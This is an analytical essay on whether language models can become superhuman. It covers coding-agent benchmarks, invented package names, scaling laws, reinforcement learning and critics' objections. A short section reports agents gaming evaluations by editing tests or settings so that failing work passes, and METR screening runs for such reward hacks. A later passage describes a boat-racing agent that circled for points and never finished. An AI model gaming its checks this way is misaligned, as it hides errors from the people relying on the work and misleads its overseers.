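The researchers counted how many tests for new behaviour the agents passed and how many older tests they broke. If the code failed to load or run, the agent got one chance to repair it. The best system, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, passed 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour, and the average across nine combinations of model and agent was 44.8%. Even the best system broke roughly one older test for every four new ones it passed.

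The single repair did more to restore what upgrades had broken than to add features. For Opus 4.7, the share of new tests passed rose only from 58.3% to 60.8%, while precision, which falls when an upgrade breaks something that used to work, rose from 67.4% to 80.6%. Failed imports were among the errors that triggered a repair, so this fits the pattern that the kinds of errors invented names cause are easy to fix once they are detected. Most of the remaining errors were in what the code does.

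These tests date from April and May 2026, so they don't cover the models of late 2026. They were also harder than ordinary work in one respect, because the agents couldn't search the web or install packages.

#### Passing the test without doing the work

The researchers imposed those restrictions to stop agents from copying the released source code. They also replaced each package's test settings with their own, so that an agent couldn't pass by editing the settings. METR similarly searches every set of runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets a good score without solving the task, and human reviewers decide which runs to rescore.

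Cheating weakens the case for correction. The calculation with 99% of errors repaired assumes that passing a check means the error is gone. An agent that makes a failing test pass by changing the test has hidden the error, and the error will stay in the finished work. Invented names offer little room for this, since an agent can't edit PyPI's catalogue. (It could register the name itself, but that would at least leave a public trace.)

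### Real jobs and matters of judgement

METR's tasks are clearer and more self-contained than most work, as METR stresses. It found that agents do worse on "messier" tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and were timed with a small, biased sample of people, so they show almost nothing about whether AI could replace knowledge workers.

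Figures from real work have since become available, although they come from a developer. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents improved as follows on research tasks inside the company, without human help:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 (%) | Success in October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 | 46 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 | 35 |

The success rates are OpenAI's own estimates. If they are roughly right, the 50% horizon on this work was at most a few hours in October, well short of the 12 hours that METR had estimated for Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks eight months earlier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) concludes from such data that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. The two horizons come from different models and different ways of judging success, but we would expect a gap in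 this direction from METR's findings on messy tasks.

In the same figures, the longer tasks take about twice as long as the shorter ones. With a constant failure rate, the success rate on the longer tasks would be the square of the rate on the shorter ones, or about 5% in March and 21% in October. The reported rates were 13% and 35%, so success again fell more slowly with length than a constant failure rate predicts, although the longer tasks may also have been of a different kind.

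The type of task mattered at least as much as its length. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

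METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

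These failures are a more serious obstacle to general superhuman capability than invented names are, because an agent can run a script to check whether a function exists but has no comparable way to check whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

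## Would more computing power and data be enough by themselves?

Models that are poor at judging research ideas might improve with more training, as they have at many other things. Training a bigger network to predict more text probably won't be enough to produce superhuman AI. But the leading developers added other kinds of training long ago, so it is more practical to ask how capable models can become when all these kinds are combined.

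### What the scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs to predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token in a test text. It is the average of −ln p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/7 would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

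In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, data and computing power. When data was plentiful, doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. They saw no sign of the trend flattening but noted that it must eventually, since the loss can't go below zero.

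Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concluded that developers should spend extra computing power mostly on making models larger. With ten times the computing power, a developer would make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found instead that size and text should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each in this example. The results differ partly because the earlier study planned all its training runs for the same length, which made training on less data look worse than it is.

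Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much computing power as training Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tests.

Their formula for the loss is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss.
- E is the loss that would remain for an ideal model, because nobody can fully predict what people will write.
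- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^α is the penalty for having only that many.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only that much text.
- A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from the training runs.

The published constants were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a figure and found that the formula didn't fit them well. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded β too much. Taken literally, the published constants recommend about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected version agrees with Chinchilla:

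L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Here is what it predicts for Chinchilla and for some larger versions:

| Model | E | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Ten times the parameters | 1.8172 | 0.0366 | 0.0752 | 1.9290 |
| Ten times the text | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0324 | 1.9311 |
| Ten times both | 1.8172 | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |

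Multiplying the number of parameters by ten divides the size penalty by 10^0.3478, or about 2.2, and leaves the other two terms unchanged. The total loss falls by only 2.3%, and the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the right token rises from 13.9% to 14.5%. Multiplying both the parameters and the training text by ten takes about 100 times the computing power and raises that probability to 15.2%. The limit, with unlimited parameters and text, is 16.2%.

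The gains used to be much larger. The same formula predicts that giving a 100-million-parameter model ten times more parameters would cut its loss by about 17%, assuming unlimited text. Increasing size alone isn't enough, because a model of infinite size trained on Chinchilla's text would still have a loss of 1.8924, which is higher than the loss in the last row of the table.

These numbers are less precise than they look. The standard error of E alone is 0.03, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's forecasts get worse the further they go beyond the computing power of the runs used to fit it. The advice to increase model size and training text together is more reliable, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found it robust.

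### What a lower loss doesn't tell us

Even a 2% drop in loss could come with a large change in what a model can do. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps of reasoning, and training raises the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 99%. The chance of solving the whole problem then rises from 12% to 82%. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on such steps, so the average loss would barely change.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against scaling in "AI scaling myths", a June 2024 article in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They point out that scaling laws predict only how well a model guesses the next word. Users care about abilities, and no law predicts which abilities will appear in the next larger model. They allow that new abilities would be predictable if somebody found a measure that changes smoothly as models grow, but finding one is hard, especially for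 tasks that combine several skills.

Rare facts, such as the names of obscure packages, have the same problem. Suppose further training raises the probability a model gives the right token in some package name from 0.1% to 99%. If that token comes up once in a billion tokens, the average loss falls by about 0.000000007. A million such facts would together lower it by about 0.007, or 15% of what ten times more parameters bring in the table. So a developer who sees the predicted fall in loss can't tell whether the model has learned a million package names or has merely become better at common phrases. To find out, the developer has to test the model on package names directly. Such tests suggest that larger models in the same family invent fewer names, at least among small models.

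### The case for scaling

The best-known argument for scaling is what the AI researcher Rich Sutton called the "Bitter Lesson". According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the lesson is that general methods that use a lot of computation usually beat methods that build in our own ways of thinking. In the 1970s, for example, researchers turned doctors' knowledge of infections into hundreds of if-then rules, but the program lacked any expertise the doctors couldn't put into words. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, later beat the best chess software without learning from any human games.

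The Bitter Lesson supports using more computation, but it doesn't show that predicting text is the right use for it. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. David Silver, who led that line of research, has started a company to build systems that learn from experience without imitating human data. So someone can accept the Bitter Lesson and still doubt that LLMs are the way to superhuman AI.

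The record of LLMs since 2020 provides a more direct argument. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The believer notes that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of its computing power. He also asks why a hard limit should lie just above the current level, when earlier models had gained common sense and simple reasoning without hitting one.

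Patel's sceptic replied that the models were terrible at long tasks. On SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing real software, GPT-4 had solved 1.7% of the problems and Claude 2 4.8%. That objection is much weaker now, because the best models of early 2026 could complete many tasks that take people hours. But the believer can't attribute all of this progress to scaling, because developers also changed their methods.

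### Is there enough text?

A model 100 times the size of Chinchilla would need 140 trillion training tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama 3, which it released in 2024, on 15 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote at the time that companies were already using all the readily available sources of data.

They also doubted that YouTube would help much. Its 150 billion minutes of video would give over 20 trillion words if somebody spoke throughout at a normal pace of about 150 words a minute. But much of it is music, still images or video games, and a developer would have to remove duplicates and rubbish from the rest. They think the better question is how much each additional token will cost, since there is always more text somewhere and copyright holders now want payment.

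Patel's sceptic extrapolated from scaling laws to estimate that training an AI to write a convincing scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations. By the usual rule, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10³⁵ operations would require roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens, nearly 40,000 times what Llama 3 used.

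Scaling on text would be hopeless if the estimate of 10³⁵ operations were right, but the estimate assumes that a model can become good at long work only by getting extremely good at predicting text. The 100,000-line compiler that Claude agents wrote in 2026 suggests that this assumption is wrong, because no developer can have used anywhere near 10³⁵ operations, which is more than 100 billion times what Chinchilla used. A compiler isn't a scientific paper, but models can evidently learn to do at least some long work with far less computation.

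Narayanan and Kapoor say that better filtering can produce equally capable models from much less text. Developers train small models for longer than the scaling laws recommend. The smallest Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A smaller model costs less to run, which matters more to a company with many users.

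#### Did scaling hit a wall in 2024?

In late 2024, three news organisations reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models (Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, *Is AI progress slowing down?*). The Information reported that employees said OpenAI's next model, Orion, was better at language but perhaps no better than its predecessors at coding (quoted in *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?*). OpenAI later released Orion as GPT-4.5.

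Marcus took this as a sign that pure scaling had failed. His most important example was Grok 3, which xAI trained with 15 times the computing power of Grok 2. It still made mistakes in basic maths and spelling, and when Marcus tried it, it described an earthquake in Montana that had never happened.

These errors don't show that the scaling laws broke down. Using 15 times more computing power than Chinchilla should lower the loss by about 3%, and by less if the starting model is already larger. There is no reason to expect a change that small to remove every false statement. The example does count against the view that one or two more rounds of scaling would make models reliable. In 2022, Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, declared the game over and said that it was "all about scale now".

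### Reinforcement learning and its price

The data shortage may matter less if models can produce useful training material themselves. In 2023 Patel's sceptic said that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning increases a model's underlying abilities. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has since become a standard part of training, and Transformer credits it with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and using computers. Each attempt that passes its check gives the model a training example that no human had to write.

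Narayanan and Kapoor argued that generated text would not simply replace human text as training data, and that endless self-improvement would be rare. But they said something like AlphaZero's self-play might be valuable for writing code, because a computer can check the results.

This kind of training is expensive for what the model learns from each attempt. Suppose an attempt takes 10,000 tokens. If the model were learning to predict an existing text of that length, it would get a correction for every token. With a pass-or-fail reward, it gets one verdict on the whole attempt. And if it succeeds only 1% of the time, it has to write about a million tokens for each success:

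10,000 tokens ÷ 0.01 = 1,000,000 tokens

Ord has argued that the cost of scaling reinforcement learning is a reason to expect slower progress. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer, because a task that takes an agent a whole day gives only one result to train on.

Patel's believer answered part of this by arguing that reinforcement learning becomes practical once a model gets the right answer at least occasionally, after which its success rate rises. At a 50% success rate, the same training needs only 20,000 tokens per success. A larger or better-trained starting model succeeds more often, so scaling up pretraining reduces the compute that reinforcement learning needs. The two kinds of feedback also differ in value, and a million corrections on shopping pages may teach a model less about programming than one working program does.

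A harder limit to overcome is that some tasks have no checkable answer. In early 2025, Marcus observed that every company with a reasoning model was promoting its results in maths and coding. He thought this was because developers can generate large amounts of verified data in those fields, and he doubted that the method would work on open-ended problems. METR's results from November 2026 fit that prediction fairly well so far, with rapid gains on checkable tasks and weak results on judgement. The gap may not last, because human experts or other models could also grade open-ended work, though less reliably than a test can grade a program.

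### What "scaling alone" means now

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 came out later and is more capable. If that is right, total training compute isn't the only thing that determines how capable a model is. A bigger GPT-5 might still have been better. OpenAI may have found that, for a while, spending money on reinforcement learning improved its models more than spending the same amount on prediction training.

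Besides reinforcement learning, recent systems benefit from reasoning longer before they answer and from using tools. Longer reasoning also uses more computing power, but it does so for every answer instead of once during training. Marcus agrees that longer reasoning helps with some problems. He calls it the next thing to try to scale, but doubts that customers will accept the expense if errors remain.

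How one answers the question in this section's heading therefore depends on what one counts:

- If scaling means only more parameters and more text, then it probably isn't enough. The loss falls slowly, good text is limited, and developers themselves have moved on. Nobody can prove it, because no company is going to spend billions on finding out how good a pure text predictor could get.
- If scaling also includes more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, the answer is open. Progress on checkable tasks has been fast through 2026 without any clear sign of stopping, and the main doubts are about cost and about tasks that no program can grade.
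- If it also includes tools and better algorithms, the word doesn't exclude very much. A critic who says that this won't be enough is making a far stronger claim than one who says that text prediction won't be.

Only the strongest of these claims would support P4, the premise that nothing anyone does to an LLM will supply what it lacks. In his article, Marcus argues mainly for the weakest. If scaling fails in his sense, P4 is still unsupported, because the other methods people apply to an LLM might supply what it lacks. He even says that scaling may be part of the solution, alongside genuinely new ideas.

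### What researchers expect

The most widely quoted survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

AAAI (2025) published the results in March. Of the 475 participants, 67% worked mainly at universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. They could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions about reasoning and 31% answered those about robots and other physical systems, so the 76% may well refer to far fewer than 475 people, and perhaps to those with the strongest views on AGI.

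The question was about scaling current approaches in general, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether, say, reinforcement learning on an LLM counts as current or new. It also asked about AGI, which most definitions place below superhuman performance. If scaling won't get to AGI, it presumably won't get to anything higher. But the respondents didn't say that LLMs can't be part of such a system. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. An LLM that writes proofs in Lean and has a program check them already combines a neural network with symbolic techniques to some extent.

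People in companies tend to be more optimistic. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports two explanations. Kristian Kersting, a professor in Darmstadt, suspects the optimism is marketing, since companies have made large investments that "have to pay off". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggests that people who believe in the current techniques are more likely to join the companies that use them. If he is right, neither group is a neutral sample. The survey is also dated, since it came out before GPT-5 and all the models of 2026.

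Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is less certain than either camp. In a 2026 podcast interview that Transformer quotes, he said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and gave a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. Even the first possibility includes some innovation, so he isn't predicting that scaling alone will work.

Patel's own forecast from December 2023 has the same feature. He gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that LLMs and anything like them would fail. A reader can consistently agree with both Patel's 70% and the AAAI majority if "current approaches" excludes the better algorithms.

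OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and thinks research matters more again, "just with big computers". Companies seem to be preparing both for scaling to be enough and for new ideas to be needed. They keep expanding their computing power, but OpenAI has also hired Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer network design behind today's LLMs, to look for new designs.

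## What do critics say language models lack, and how strong is each case?

Critics say language models lack at least four things, which new ideas would have to supply if scaling alone is not enough. For P4, it matters where each fault lies. No amount of training would fix a fault in the architecture (the way the network is built). Developers can fix a fault in the training by training differently, and users can fix one that appears only in a model without tools by adding the tools.

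| Proposed lack | Main critics | Where the fault seems to lie |
|---|---|---|
| A model of how the world works | Yann LeCun | Mostly in the training data and in what the network learns to predict |
| Explicit facts and rules | Gary Marcus | Mostly in using a model without tools |
| Learning on the job and from little data | Richard Sutton, Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel | In how developers train and deploy models |
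| New ideas | Yuan Cao | Unclear |

### A model of the world

LeCun's broader objection, beyond his formula about compounding errors, is that LLMs can't foresee what their actions will do. In October 2026 he said in Seoul that any system acting "in the real world or the digital world" needs this ability, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). He told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that LLMs are "completely incapable" of it. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative to LLMs.

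LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics. He told Gamble that LLMs work well in those fields because reasoning in them consists of manipulating symbols. His view therefore gives only limited support to the argument from invented code, because its evidence comes from a field he already treats as an exception.

"Completely incapable" also overstates the case. In the benchmark by Erfanian and colleagues, the best models could usually tell working code from code with one false name, which comes close to predicting what will happen when the code runs. A coding agent often doesn't need to predict this, because it can run the code in an isolated environment and see what happens. Nobody can test actions on a power plant that way, so LeCun's objection is much stronger for physical work.

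#### The Othello study

Two well-known experiments tested whether a network trained only to predict sequences can learn a model of the world that produced them. Both used small transformers, the type of network that LLMs use.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs on an 8-by-8 grid. The model was given neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

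Memorising the games can't explain this. When the researchers removed every game with one opening move from the training data, about a quarter of all possible games, the retrained network still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network, to work out from the first network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. At best, the probe was wrong about 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers edited its activity until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predicted moves shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board.

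*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested the same idea on seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they too learned the layout of the board.

#### The New York study

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, reached a much less favourable result. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides between Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. One model learned from shortest routes, one from slightly varied shortest routes and one from random wandering. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

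But checking whether turns are legal is a weak test, since many corners allow the same turns. So the researchers also tested the models on pairs of different routes to the same corner, with the same final destination. A driver with a correct map would accept the same continuations after either route. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk model's directions, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

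The weakness appeared when the researchers forced the models to take detours. When they replaced 10% of the shortest-route model's turns with the legal turn it ranked least likely, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%. Under the same test, almost all of the random-walk model's routes were valid, and about half were still valid when they replaced 75% of its turns.

This looked like good evidence that accurate predictions can hide an incoherent map, but for the random-walk model it no longer does. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports that 99.6% of the intersections could be reliably identified from the model's internal activity. The researchers also "teleported" the taxi by editing its encoded position. In a test of 200 cases, the model chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% after edits towards random intersections.

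So the model had learned the map well but sometimes lost track of its location. This happened mainly on long rides that were still far from their destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of training but 5.4% of the test. The signal for the current intersection weakened, and the signals for other intersections overwhelmed it. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

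#### What decides whether a network learns the map

The models trained on sensible routes did have poor maps. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of the intersections in the model trained on shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained on varied shortest routes. The same pattern appeared when Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to the two Othello networks. The network trained on random games passed, and the one trained on championship games failed.

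Random data covers situations that experts avoid, which may be why models learn the map better from it. The random datasets were also much larger, with 91 million taxi rides against 2.9 million for shortest routes. Size probably isn't the whole explanation, because the varied shortest routes came to 31 million rides and produced a map almost as bad as the one from shortest routes.

The training goal matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes transformers that learn to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. Beckmann and colleagues compared such a model with an ordinary one of the same size, both trained on random walks. A probe correctly identified which intersection a turn leads to in 94.8% of cases for the model that predicts its internal states and 81.9% for the ordinary one. Predicting internal states is close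 to what LeCun recommends, and here it helped without replacing the transformer.

These results suggest that a poor world model comes mostly from training. They come from tiny worlds with fixed rules, though, and the evidence on full-sized LLMs is less encouraging. Vafa and colleagues tested eight LLMs on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored 0.21 on the consistency test. The best of the eight scored 0.53. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the test needs repeating with newer models.

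Some API hallucinations resemble the lost taxi, though this is only an analogy. A model that writes `df["price"].to_numpy().fillna(0)` is using a real method but failing to track which object it is calling it on. An invented package is more like a street that does not exist. Human-written code may also resemble the sensible taxi routes, because people mostly publish calls that work. If so, letting a model run its own code and giving it the error messages should help, as random walks helped the taxi model.

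### LeCun's alternative and other world models

LeCun recommends a design called JEPA, for Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. In Gamble's interview, he gives the example of a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall when the hand lets go, but nobody can predict the exact direction, let alone every pixel of the next video frame. He says he spent about ten years failing with systems that tried to predict pixels. A JEPA instead predicts a compressed description that can leave out the unpredictable details.

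A version for planning has an encoder E, which turns an observation *x* into a list of numbers, and a predictor P, which estimates the next list from the current one and an action *a*. Training reduces the distance between:

P(E(xₜ), aₜ) and E(xₜ₊₁)

The network could reduce the distance to zero by giving every observation the same description, but its predictions would then be useless. According to *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), developers usually prevent this by adding a second term to the training goal or by slowly updating the encoder that supplies the targets.

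To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions in the predictor and looks for one whose predicted result is close to the goal description. It carries out the start of that sequence, observes the result and plans again. LeCun regards this kind of search as real reasoning, and the written-out reasoning of LLMs as a very inefficient approximation to it.

Here is what JEPA systems have done so far:

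- V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, let a robot move objects it had never seen before, Transformer reports. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the planning version takes about 16 seconds per action, while planning with generated pixels takes about four minutes. It is a large gain, but a job of 50 actions would still need more than 13 minutes of planning.
- *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) compares the two kinds of prediction in a simple controlled environment. They did about equally well on short, easy tasks, but predicting descriptions worked noticeably better on tasks that needed 25 planning steps.
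- Balestriero (2026), in *LeWAM*, reports a JEPA that learns to act and to predict at the same time. Compared with earlier JEPAs, success rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks.

The last figure is rapid progress, but it also means the new system failed on more than half of the long tasks. A critic who takes such failures as proof that LLMs are a dead end would have to conclude the same about JEPAs.

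A JEPA also doesn't automatically detect when a situation is unfamiliar. If it always returns a prediction, it has much the same problem as a language model that always returns a package name, whether or not the package exists. *GURU* (2026) describes a system intended for spacecraft and nuclear reactors that includes a JEPA and a separate check that recognises unfamiliar situations and lets the system refuse to act.

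Other companies build world models that generate video or 3D scenes. One such model, World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), is a transformer, and the company says it improves with more computing power. So building world models doesn't necessarily require abandoning transformers or scaling.

Scores in this area can depend on how the test was run. Inc. Russia reports that Odyssey announced a score of 66.1 for its Odyssey-3 model on a test of physical realism. That score came from a single run in which a selection method chose one of eight videos for each task. Without that selection, the average over four runs was 63.37. Odyssey's co-founder Oliver Cameron told Transformer that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to a language model from 2019.

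None of these systems has been shown to write software, prove theorems or do research. LeCun wants to use his for things like factories, engines and medical treatment. They could be very useful there, but that wouldn't show whether LLMs can become superhuman at intellectual work.

### Explicit facts and rules

Marcus thinks language models hallucinate because they have no separate record of facts to consult. He has long favoured neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, facts and rules.

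Invented names bear more directly on this objection than on the others. A database that contains a package name returns it every time, whereas the models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* often failed to recall facts they had stored, a problem that more storage would not fix. But those models did better when they could reason before answering, and Ferrando and colleagues found that a network can carry some internal sign of whether a name is familiar. Language models therefore seem to have an unreliable record rather than none.

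Transformer describes neurosymbolic AI as a combination of LLMs with structured, symbolic reasoning. Read broadly, that description covers an LLM that looks names up in a registry. The registry is an explicit list of facts, and the check applies an exact rule, rejecting any name that isn't on the list. PackMonitor enforces the rule while the model writes.

On a stricter reading, a lookup falls far short of reasoning with explicit concepts. It can't derive a new fact from two old ones, and it doesn't take into account what a package is for, so PackMonitor can steer a model to a useless one.

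Either reading weakens the argument from invented code. If a lookup counts, Marcus was right about the remedy, but P4 is false for package names because people have already added lookups to existing LLMs. If it doesn't count, something else must be missing, and invented package names are poor evidence for that because a simple lookup removes them.

Explicit rules work well for package registries, compilers and formal proofs, where somebody can state exactly what is correct, but nobody has written down the rules for a good research idea. Marcus's objection is therefore strongest against an LLM used on its own in fields where exact checks exist, and those are also the fields where developers can most easily add such checks.

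### Learning on the job and from little data

Suppose a programmer tells a model on Monday that the package `sheet_deduper` doesn't exist, and the model suggests a real one instead. A human colleague would remember the correction, but the model may well suggest `sheet_deduper` again in a new conversation on Tuesday, because Monday's conversation didn't change its weights.

Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, said in 2025 that his main reason for doubting that AGI was very close was that models don't keep learning as people use them. He compared correcting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told him later that year that models don't retain what people tell them and that fixing such problems would take about a decade. Sutton made a more fundamental criticism,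 telling Patel that LLMs learn to imitate what people say instead of learning from what happens when they act, and that they have no real goal by which to judge whether a result was good.

#### Notes, searches and retraining

Developers have three partial substitutes for this kind of learning.

Notes and searches work very well for single facts. Jain and colleagues found this for function arguments, and Spira and colleagues found it for the addresses of new projects. A package released last week is therefore a problem only if the model doesn't look it up.

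Long conversations are a weaker substitute. The agents that Lyu and colleagues restarted with only the code made faster early progress, so the code seems to have been a better memory than the full history. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues, which found that language models can pick up a new structure from their context but still fail to use it when they need it. Patel's saxophone student, who has read the notes but can't play, has a similar problem.

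Retraining changes a model's weights, but it can damage other skills, as it did when Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned models to invent fewer packages. BOUND largely avoided this damage, but it only made the models prefer real names to invented ones, which is much less than learning a job.

So the substitutes are adequate for facts but unproven for skills. Testing Patel's claim properly would require letting an agent work on the same project for months, with notes and occasional retraining, and measuring whether it improves as much as a new employee does.

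This objection is mostly about current practice. Companies freeze a model's weights before releasing it, but the transformer design doesn't require that. Whether frequent updates would be safe, cheap and effective enough is still an open engineering problem, and that isn't enough to establish P4.

#### How little data do people need?

LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. Waymo's self-driving system needed far more practice, which Transformer puts at over 200 million miles on real roads, plus billions in simulation. But that system isn't an LLM, so needing a lot of data is a problem for neural networks more generally.

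The teenager has also been learning about the physical world for 16 years. LeCun's own estimate shows how much that could matter. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye sends about a million bytes per second to the brain:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

This is about as much as all the text used to train a large LLM. LeCun concludes that text alone will never be enough. The same figure undermines the idea that children learn from little data, at least if we count raw bytes. (Most of those bytes are repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next, so the comparison is very rough.)

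It would be fairer to compare how a person and a model learn something new when both already have broad experience. Inc. Russia reports Odyssey's claim that about two hours of recordings from the game *GTA V* were enough to train a controller for its world model, and that the controller also worked in *Red Dead Redemption 2* without further training. If independent tests confirm this, learning a new skill quickly may depend mainly on what the system learned beforehand.

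#### Learning from experience alone

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards partly answers Sutton, because it trains the model on whether its own attempts worked. Transformer argues, however, that most of such a model's knowledge still comes from human text, and that the model performs poorly when no clear reward exists.

David Silver, who studied under Sutton, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build AI that learns from experience alone but has no product yet. The best evidence for this approach is still AlphaZero, which had exact rules and a clear winner in every game, and most work has neither. In an early OpenAI experiment described in Transformer, agents in a boat-racing game learned to score by circling and collecting points, and never finished the race. Learning only from rewards gives a system a goal, as Sutton wants, but that goal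 may not be the one its designers intended.

### New ideas

Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Unreasonable Labs, doubts that LLMs can invent anything truly new. He told the publication Transformer that an LLM is "a very, very dense net", whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but always has some holes. He thinks people arrived at ideas such as numbers and entropy by continually revising their web of concepts, whereas an LLM can only recombine what it has stored because its weights and architecture stay fixed after training. He wants to add a symbolic procedure that can change the model's concepts while it works.

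Fixed weights don't by themselves prevent new results. A chess program's weights usually stay fixed during a game, and it still finds moves that nobody has played before. An LLM can also write down an intermediate idea and build on it, so its input changes even though its weights don't. Cao's argument would have to show that there are ideas an LLM can't reach this way, and the image of a net doesn't show that.

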